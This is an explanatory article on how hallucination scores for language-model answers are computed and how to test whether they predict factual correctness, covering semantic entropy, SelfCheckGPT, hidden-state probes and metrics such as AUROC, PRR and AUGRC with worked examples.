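# Testing whether a hallucination score predicts factual correctness

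## What it means for a hallucination score to predict correctness

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Some of its answers to questions are fluent but wrong, and researchers call these hallucinations. A hallucination score is a number computed for an answer, where a higher number is meant to indicate that the answer is more likely to be wrong. A detector is a method that computes such a score, whether or not it also sets a threshold for flagging answers. If the score works, a company can withhold a doubtful answer, pass it to a person or look up the fact, without having to check every answer by hand.

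*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and its target is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Suppose a model answers KRAS G12D, and a detector gives that wrong answer a high hallucination score, 0.8. This one case is very weak evidence that the detector works, because it might give 0.8 to every answer, every answer about drugs, or every long answer. To learn whether the score predicts correctness, a tester has to collect many answers, find out independently which are wrong, and see whether the wrong ones tend to have higher scores.

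A hallucination score of 0.8 means that an answer has an 80 percent chance of being wrong only if about 80 percent of all answers with that score are wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls predictions calibrated when their probabilities coincide with the frequencies of the outcomes. Many hallucination scores are not probabilities, and the usual tests measure only whether they rank wrong answers above right ones. A detector that gave 0.8 to every wrong answer and 0.7 to every right one would rank them perfectly, but neither score would be usable as the probability of an error.

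### Truth and support

Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, while faithfulness is whether the documents given to the model support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an invented document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games were held according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That answer is true but unsupported, whereas Mars would have been supported but false.

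The literature uses "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, but Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data. On their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics host, even after the Paris games made that answer out of date. Most research on detectors defines a hallucination more simply, as an incorrect answer. That definition is the useful one for the sotorasib question, because a doctor wants to know whether the answer is true.

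An answer can meet one standard and fail the other even in simple question answering, where the only document is a short reference answer stored with the question. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both standards precisely by treating an answer as a set of claims. An answer fails the faithfulness standard if the reference does not support at least one of its claims. It fails the factual standard if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and untrue. For example, suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference is "Portugal". "Spain" fails both standards. "Portugal, whose capital is Porto" also fails both, because the claim about the capital is unsupported and false. "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" fails only the faithfulness standard, because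 the claim about the capital is true but the reference does not mention it.

### Error counts, detectors and tests of detectors

Many published hallucination figures come not from detectors but from benchmarks that put a fixed set of questions to a model and count how often it errs. *All evaluations*, a listing by the independent model tester Artificial Analysis, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy on one such benchmark, AA-Omniscience, at 79 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. These figures help a buyer choose between models, but a user can't use them to judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

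A detector addresses that user's problem because it scores the individual answer. Testing the detector is a separate step, and the result describes the detector rather than the model. The model's error rate doesn't determine how good the detector is.

### Tokens, sampling and hidden states

Hallucination detectors rely on how a language model generates an answer. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with a probability of 0.36.

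Sampling means picking each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its own unadjusted probabilities. Sampling can therefore produce different answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sotorasib question because a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D under identical instructions.

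A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for one token position at one layer as it passes text through its stack of layers. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the list has 4,096 numbers (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*). Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, but they carry information about the text and, to some extent, about the answer to come. Researchers can therefore train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a hidden state whether an answer is wrong.

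### Before the answer and after it

A method can estimate the risk of error before the model answers, or afterward by examining the answer. Kadavath and colleagues named one measure of each kind. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated without reference to any proposed answer. P(True) is the probability that a specific answer is correct.

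A hallucination score computed before the model answers can predict correctness well above chance. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a very simple probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question. For six open models answering trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a similar probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests.

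This kind of forecast gives one number per question, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. If six of ten sampled answers about sotorasib are right, the best possible forecast is a 60 percent chance of success, whichever answer the user receives. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

Detection after the model has answered can use the answer itself, which should help. Seo and colleagues still prefer prediction for testing whether a model has information about its own knowledge, because they argue that detection may turn into reading comprehension once the answer is visible. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in prediction. A model that learns to estimate P(IK) may only be learning how hard a question is in general. They found some evidence against this explanation, since their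 models predicted their own successes somewhat better than those of another model.

Some methods, such as Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy, fall between the two. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. The model has to write answers first, but the score describes the question more than any one answer.

### Uncertainty is not error

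Semantic entropy and many other scores measure uncertainty, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. Uncertainty depends only on the model, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the facts. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model will put most of its probability on that misconception, and its answers will all agree and all be wrong.

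On the birth-year questions in *No Answer Needed*, the probe rated some wrong answers as likely to be right and some correct answers as unlikely to be. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and the probe rated this among the answers most likely to be right. The model correctly gave 1948 for the actor Jim Carter, and the probe rated that answer among the least likely to be right. Sometimes the measuring method creates the apparent doubt. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service, some sampled answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The method counted these as different meanings and reported high uncertainty about a correct answer.

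Confident errors are not rare. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) made small changes to prompts to get wrong answers from models on questions they otherwise answered correctly. Between 10 and 40 percent of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and many correct answers were below it. The prompts were chosen to provoke errors, so the percentages may not hold in ordinary use. But the results show that a valid measure of uncertainty may still predict error poorly, and that only a comparison with known correctness can establish how well it does.

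### The validation experiment

Most studies make the comparison in much the same way. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues' re-examination of earlier results, has a typical set-up and is the example in several of the steps below.

1. Collect questions with known answers. Janiak and colleagues took between 3,600 and 4,200 from each of three public collections, one of them made up of real Google queries. If the model is strong in some subjects and weak in others, a detector can do well merely by recognising the subject.

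2. Obtain answers, preferably by having the model under study write them. Janiak and colleagues generated one main answer per question at a temperature of 0.1. Where a dataset supplies ready-made right and wrong answers instead, their wording may betray them: a control that compared only the texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one popular dataset, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, showed.

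3. Compute a hallucination score for each answer, without letting the detector see the reference answer. Several of the detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* needed ten further answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 1. A researcher who adjusts a detector's settings on the test questions will get a result that is too good.

4. Assign correctness labels, the verdicts of right or wrong against which the scores will be judged. The verdict may come from people, from a count of words shared with the reference, or from a second language model acting as judge. A poor rule can flatter a detector: one score's AUROC was 0.852 when Janiak and colleagues labelled by word overlap, and 0.584 when a judging model labelled the same answers.

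5. Compare the scores with the labels, usually by AUROC. A good overall figure can hide a whole class of errors that the detector misses.

6. Compare the result with baselines, meaning simple predictors that see only surface features such as the length of the answer. Without them, nobody can tell whether an elaborate method has found anything more than length, and in the programming study mentioned above the length of the prompt alone reached 0.657.

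7. Repeat the test on new data: other questions, other subjects, other models. A detector may have learned the quirks of one collection, as happened to a classifier in *No Answer Needed* that saw only the wording of the questions and fell from 0.852 on trivia to 0.630 on birth years.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy this way across 30 combinations of task and model. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a simpler entropy measure that ignores meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on hidden states. An AUROC of 0.790 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right answer about four times in five.

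The labels in that test counted every wrong answer as an error, including mistakes that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from its training data. Semantic entropy is not designed to catch those mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how well it detects the arbitrary, changeable errors it was built for. A user who only wants to know whether an answer is true also needs to find the consistent mistakes, so missing them still counts as a failure for that user.

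## How hallucination scores are computed

The choice of score depends on what the tester can observe. A company that sells access to a model may return only text, or text with token probabilities. Hidden states are normally available only to people who run the model themselves. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) sorts 46 scores by the access they require and tests them on three open models. Many of the 46 are variations on a few calculations. Some of these calculations produce a probability that the answer is right, and subtracting it from 1 gives a hallucination score.

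### Token probabilities

The scores that take the least compute use only the probabilities the model produced while writing the answer. They are based on the assumption that a model concentrates its probability on one continuation when its training text covered the fact well, and spreads it over many otherwise. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" is likely to get a high probability, because Messi appears often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the model may well pick a wrong one.

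Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Software usually takes its negative logarithm, so that improbable answers get high scores. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, and with natural logarithms throughout:

sequence score = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Some papers use the negative of the probability, or 1 minus the probability. All three versions rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

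Almost every token has a probability below 1, so extra tokens lower an answer's probability and raise its score. Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question once in 3 tokens and once in a sentence of 12 tokens, and every token has a probability of 0.9. The short answer has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a score of 0.32. The long one has a probability of 0.9¹², or 0.28, and a score of 1.26. The long answer's score is four times as high, although every token was equally probable and both answers may state the same fact. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that other scores can also depend on length if they use sequence probabilities.

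Perplexity removes the effect by averaging over the tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T]

Both answers now score 1.11. But an average can hide the one token that matters. If 11 tokens of the long answer have a probability of 0.99 and the token naming the mutation has a probability of 0.3, the perplexity is 1.12, barely higher than before. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried a score that uses only the least probable token in a sentence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) also object, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, that averaging amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which may be false when the question calls for a word or two.

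These scores need token probabilities but don't require the model to generate more text. A tester can feed existing text back through the model and record the probability of each token, as Agnimo and colleagues did with answers that human annotators had already marked. If a company's model returns only text, the tester can compute the probabilities with a second, open model, but they then describe the second model's uncertainty.

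### Claim-conditioned probability

A token can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the truth of the answer. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a generated biography. The model may be uncertain whether to mention a person's field of study or year of graduation next, whether to write "art" or "painting", or whether the person studied painting or sculpture. Only the third kind bears on whether the claim is true, and claim-conditioned probability is meant to isolate it.

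The calculation relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small language model that compares two texts. It decides whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For each word of the answer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote.
2. Put each alternative into the sentence in place of the original word, and let the NLI model compare the two versions.
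3. Count an alternative as having the same meaning if the new version entails the original, and as a rival if it contradicts the original. Discard neutral alternatives, because they belong to a different kind of claim.
4. Divide the total probability of the words with the same meaning by the total probability of those words and the rivals together.

Suppose a model writes "She graduated in painting", and the probabilities after "in" were 0.40 for "painting", 0.20 for "art", 0.15 for "sculpture" and 0.25 for "1931". The plain probability of "painting" is 0.40. If the NLI model labels "art" as equivalent, "sculpture" as a contradiction and "1931" as neutral, the claim-conditioned probability is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80.

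The score for a whole claim is 1 minus the product of these values over its words, with function words such as "the" counted as 1. Each content word can lower the product and so raise the score, which makes claims with more content words more likely to look doubtful.

Fadeeva and colleagues first use a language model to split the text into single claims, so that they can flag one false detail in an otherwise accurate biography. In a generated biography of Madonna, their method highlighted a false claim about her number of awards, while plain sequence probability highlighted a correct claim. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 survey of uncertainty methods, gives the general reason for scoring claims: a whole answer is often too coarse a unit for judging correctness, and a single token is too small to carry a meaning.

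The NLI comparisons added 8 percent to the running time in Fadeeva and colleagues' test, or 3 percent with a smaller NLI model, not counting the time to split the text into claims. Published results under this name don't always come from the same calculation. In the software that Agnimo and colleagues used, the NLI model compares the alternative tokens without the sentence around them.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

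A tester can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the usual reasoning behind this method. Training rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge answers anyway. Because the answer isn't based on stable knowledge, it changes from one sample to the next.

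Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out probability is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Semantic entropy treats each meaning, rather than each string of words, as an outcome.

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times. Six answers name KRAS G12C in various wordings, three name KRAS G12D, and one names EGFR, a different protein. An NLI model or a general language model sorts the answers into clusters, putting two together only if each entails the other. This rule explains the false alarm about BSkyB's launch, because "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998", even though the full date entails the year. The software attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because the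 words "KRAS G12C" alone aren't a complete claim.

The clusters hold 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers, so:

semantic entropy = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30. An entropy measure that ignored meaning would also give 2.30 if all ten answers were worded differently but meant the same thing.

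This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only text. If token probabilities are available, the software can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster instead of counting the answers. Sorting the answers into clusters takes little computation because the software compares each new answer with just one member of each existing cluster. The sorting can also introduce errors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared people's groupings of answers with those produced by several automatic methods, including a large language model, a smaller NLI model, and a method based on numerical representations of the answers. None of these three agreed best with people on every measure.

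Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters. If six answers had named G12D and three G12C, it would still be 0.90.

#### Contradiction checks

Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which scores a particular answer rather than the question. They generated one main answer at a temperature of 0 and 20 samples at a temperature of 1. For each sentence of the main answer, an NLI model then estimated the probability that each sample contradicts it. The sentence's score is the average of those probabilities.

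This example uses the ten sotorasib answers as the samples and assumes for simplicity that the NLI model outputs only 0 or 1. If the main answer names G12C, four of the ten samples contradict it, and the score is 0.4. If it names G12D, seven contradict it, and the score is 0.7. SelfCheckGPT can therefore give different scores to two answers to the same question, but the more common answer always gets the lower score. If most of the samples repeat a misconception, the correct answer gets the higher hallucination score.

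SelfCheckGPT also comes in several versions. One asks a language model whether a sample supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The versions differ in how they treat a sample that doesn't mention the fact at all:

- The version that asks about support should count such a sample as evidence against the sentence.
- Manakul and colleagues' NLI version drops the "neutral" label and divides all the probability between entailment and contradiction, so an irrelevant sample can still raise the score.
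- The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a collection of detectors and tests, keeps the neutral label, so an irrelevant sample should have little effect. It then uses the score of the worst sentence for the whole answer.

Omissions matter most in long texts, where two samples may cover different facts. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues broke a biography into claims and had a language model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the results over the questions.

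One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later system in the same line of research, uses a simpler check that needs no NLI model. It counts how often each word of the answer, or a word very close to it in meaning, occurs in the samples, and words that occur rarely raise the score.

#### Spread among hidden states

EigenScore measures disagreement without comparing the texts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled ten answers and took the hidden state at the last token of each one, from the middle layer of the model. From these they computed a covariance matrix, a ten-by-ten table of how closely each pair of hidden states is related. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ₁₀, measure how far the hidden states spread in different directions. The score is the average of their logarithms:

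EigenScore = (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₁₀) / 10

For example, if there are only two answers and their hidden states have length 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 when the hidden states are identical, and 1 and 1 when they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues add 0.001 to each eigenvalue because zero has no logarithm. The score is then about −3.1 for the identical pair and about 0 for the pair at right angles.

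EigenScore requires access to hidden states and assumes that distances between them reflect differences in meaning, but it doesn't require a yes-or-no judgment about whether two answers mean the same thing, because it uses their degree of similarity. To try to address errors that a model repeats in every sample, Chen and colleagues also clipped the most extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer during generation, which they expected to reduce overconfident answers.

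#### The cost of sampling

All these methods must generate extra answers, usually 5 to 10 according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, which multiplies the computation needed to answer by about the same factor. The result also depends on how the tester samples. Near a temperature of zero, the answers will be almost identical whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature could matter considerably, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling mattered little. Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues at 1, so a difference between their published results may partly reflect this setting.

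### The model's assessment of its own answer

To compute P(True), the software gives the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. It then reads the probability that the next token is "True". If that probability is 0.2, the hallucination score is 0.8. This takes one more run of the model and access to its token probabilities. If only the model's text is available, the tester can ask ten times and count how often the model replies "True".

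The method assumes that a model can recognise a wrong answer it has just written. This is plausible when the error came from an unlucky random choice between tokens, but less so when the model learned a misconception, which can influence both the answer and the assessment.

Many studies use a more elaborate version of P(True). Kadavath and colleagues found that the model's assessment improves if it first sees several of its own sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues included sampled answers too, and added up to 20 solved examples to the prompt, each with the correct verdict. Kossen and colleagues interpret such a prompt as teaching the model that varied answers are probably wrong. This version is partly a sampling method, and it needs correctness labels for its examples.

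Stated confidence is a simpler method, in which the model writes how sure it is, in words or as a number. If it writes "80 percent", the hallucination score is 0.2. Kuhn and colleagues cite work from 2022 that trained models to describe their confidence this way. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) uses a current version, with a prompt that contains ten examples and tells the model to reason step by step before it gives a score.

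Stated confidence works with any model that returns text. But the model generates the number as part of that text, so it may not match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer. If a model writes "90 percent" after nearly every answer, the scores barely help the tester rank the answers.

### Probes on hidden states

The simplest kind of probe uses logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

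estimated probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b)])

For Llama 3 8B there are 4,096 weights. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 1.39 gives 0.8.

The weights have to be learned from examples, because nothing in a hidden state shows which numbers are associated with errors. Researchers collect answers, label each one right or wrong, and record the hidden states. A training program then adjusts the weights to bring the output as close as possible to 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. This approach assumes that whatever separates the two groups in training will also separate them in new data. But if the wrong answers in the training set happen to share a topic or wording, the probe can just as easily learn to detect that instead.

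The best-known probe is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It originally used a small neural network, rather than a logistic regression, to estimate the probability that a statement is true from the hidden state at its last token. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which retested the method, Azaria and Mitchell used two 32-layer models and trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained each classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth.

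Later papers use the name SAPLMA for different probes. Vazhentsev and colleagues use a linear probe on layer 16, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe a logistic probe on the last layer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) keeps the neural network, tries six layers and reports the best one for each model. *LUMOS* (2026) tries a range of layers and selects the one with the highest AUROC on a separate set of labelled data.

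Two probes from 2026 use several layers. Vazhentsev and colleagues' INTRA averages the hidden states of all the tokens using learned weights. It makes a separate estimate from each layer in the middle third of the model and combines the estimates. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT averages the hidden states over the answer at four depths in the upper part of the model and feeds the differences between these averages into a logistic regression.

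Once trained, a probe takes little extra computation to use, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA added 111 milliseconds at test time and DRIFT added 1.2 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of the model for each prompt.

#### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues designed a probe that needs no correctness labels. They train it to predict whether the semantic entropy of a question is high or low:

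1. For each training question, generate one main answer and save a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Divide the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, at the threshold that makes the values within each group most alike.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the group from the saved hidden state.

The compute-heavy sampling happens only during training. Afterward, the probe needs only a single hidden state, from the end of either the question or the answer. If it uses the one from the end of the question, it can compute a score before the model generates any of the answer.

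Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy should be easier than correctness to predict from a model's hidden states, because it depends only on the model. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors the model makes consistently, because semantic entropy misses them too.

Another way to avoid correctness labels is to measure the Mahalanobis distance from an answer's hidden state to the average of a reference set. Agnimo and colleagues interpret such scores as signs that the material is unfamiliar, which does not mean the answer is wrong.

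### Checking against outside evidence

All the methods above compute their scores from the model's own behaviour, though some use a second model to compare texts. Retrieval-based detectors check the answer against an external source. FActScore, a widely used example from 2023, splits an answer into single claims, finds relevant passages in a source such as Wikipedia, and uses a language model to judge whether the passages support each claim. The share of unsupported claims can then serve as the answer's hallucination score.

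For the sotorasib question, such a detector might find a page stating that the drug targets KRAS G12C. It could then flag G12D as wrong even if all ten sampled answers gave it. It could also check claims about events after the model's training data ended, for which Fadeeva and colleagues consider their own method of limited use.

Such a detector directly measures how faithful a claim is to the retrieved passages. Its score predicts factual correctness only if the source is accurate and covers the subject, and the search finds the right passage. A true claim will look unsupported when the search returns a page about another drug. Searching also takes time, and Vazhentsev and colleagues cite delays from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim.

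Retrieval can also be added to a method that otherwise relies on the model's own knowledge. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested stated confidence with only the claim in the prompt, and again with the top five web search results added. Comparing the two shows how much the outside evidence contributes.

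## Measuring how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones

Most of the statistics used to test hallucination scores depend only on the order in which a score ranks the answers, and a small example is enough to work through them. A model has answered ten questions, six of them correctly, and a detector has scored the answers as follows:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
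|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |

### Counting pairs

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one wrong answer and one right answer, in which the wrong answer scores higher. Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all six right answers. The one at 0.5 scores higher than four of them, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than two. The detector therefore orders 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 18 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so a detector that gave every answer the same score would get 0.5.

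The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from a second way of calculating the same number. The tester picks a threshold, flags every answer above it, and records the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers falsely flagged. At a threshold of 0.75, the tester catches 50 percent of the wrong answers and falsely flags none of the right ones. At 0.45, the tester catches 75 percent of the wrong answers and falsely flags 33 percent of the right ones. Plotting these two shares for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 0.75.

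Most tests use one answer per question, so every pair compares answers to two different questions, and a detector can do well just by identifying the subject. Suppose a test set has 100 answers about an easy subject, 10 of them wrong, and 100 about a hard subject, 60 of them wrong. A detector that gives every easy-subject answer 0.1 and every hard-subject answer 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.77, although its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

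*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of two parts, one from pairs of answers to the same question and one from pairs of answers to different questions. Any score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5 on the same-question part. If a study has only one answer per question, that part has zero weight, so question difficulty alone could produce any AUROC the study reports.

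Sampling several answers per question makes it possible to measure how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) did this for a certainty measure based on token probabilities. The measure's AUROC was 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 on pairs from different questions. The AUROC over all pairs was 0.799, close to the second figure because about 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions. A score like this can still warn a user that a question is risky, but it is little help in choosing the best of several answers.

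The same thing happens when a tester merges test sets of different difficulty. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) used a benchmark whose parts had accuracies from about 0.4 to more than 0.8. It reports the merged AUROC only for completeness, because merging can reverse the ranking of two methods. For long answers split into claims, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes a macro-AUROC, which compares claims from all the answers together, from a micro-AUROC, which compares only claims within one answer and is therefore the relevant measure for finding the false sentence in a biography.

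### Withholding the riskiest answers

Someone who runs a chatbot may care less about pairs than about how accuracy changes when the software withholds the answers with the highest scores. In the example, accuracy is 60 percent if the user sees all ten answers. Withholding the top two, which are both wrong, raises it to 75 percent (six of eight). Withholding the next two as well, which are both right, lowers it to 67 percent (four of six). Withholding a fifth, which is wrong, raises it to 80 percent (four of five).

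An operator who can accept an error rate of 20 percent could therefore show half the answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this figure, the coverage at 20 percent risk, alongside AUROC. Coverage is easier to act on than AUROC, but this figure applies to only one accepted error rate.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) summarises all the levels at once. It answers the question of how much of the possible gain from withholding answers the detector achieves. Agnimo and colleagues define it as:

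PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the software withholds more of them. In a small example with ten answers, four of them wrong, this is the average accuracy after withholding zero through nine answers. Withholding by score gives an average of 0.761, and withholding at random gives 0.600 on average. An oracle that withheld the four wrong answers first would reach 0.887. The PRR is (0.761 − 0.600)/(0.887 − 0.600), or 0.56, so the detector achieves a little over half of the possible gain over random withholding.

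Some published PRR values follow other definitions, which give different results for the same ten answers. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops the calculation once half the answers are withheld, because withholding more would be impractical in most applications. This gives 0.47. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) assumes that an oracle replaces each withheld answer with a correct one, and counts the errors that remain in the full set. This gives 0.50.

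When every label is either right or wrong, the oracle-replacement version of PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information beyond AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* found that PRR was almost perfectly correlated with AUROC and focused on AUROC. PRR is more useful for graded labels, such as the share of a biography's claims that are true, because AUROC needs a cut-off that turns each grade into right or wrong.

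#### Errors with low scores

A drawback of averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers is that an error with a very low score can have a large effect, because accuracy depends on a single answer once nine are removed. Suppose the detector had scored the wrong answer now at 0.2 below the two right answers beneath it. That would put 2 more of the 24 pairs in the wrong order and lower the average accuracy by 15 percentage points. Moving the wrong answer at 0.5 below the next two right answers would also put 2 more pairs in the wrong order, but would lower the average by only 4.5 points.

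*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in real data from image classifiers. One method scored better on the usual area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate instead of the accuracy, than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The better method made 446 errors, and a few that it had rated as very safe were enough to give it the worse score. The images behind such errors were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

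Their replacement counts the answers that are both wrong and shown to the user, as a share of all answers rather than of those shown. Averaged over all thresholds, this share is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), and lower is better. With right-or-wrong labels it follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

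For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4², or 0.14. A perfect ranking would give 0.08 and a random one 0.20. Using AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of Traub and colleagues' six datasets. AUGRC suits a buyer who is choosing a model and a detector together. It ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does when they are compared on the same set of answers, because accuracy is the same for all of them.

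### Precision and recall

If a person has to check every flagged answer, the main concern is precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. In the example, flagging two answers gives 100 percent precision and 50 percent recall. Flagging five gives 60 and 75 percent, and flagging eight gives 50 and 100 percent.

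The area under this curve, AUPRC, is roughly the average of the precision at each wrong answer. For the ten answers it is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/4, or 0.775. An uninformative detector gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong, which is 0.4 here. If 75 percent of the answers were wrong, an AUPRC of 0.775 would be barely above chance, so a reported AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate.

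The figure also depends on whether the tester measures how well a score finds wrong answers, as Agnimo and colleagues do, or right ones, as *LoRU* (2026) does. Measuring how well it finds right ones would give 0.84 for the same ten answers, with a chance level of 0.6.

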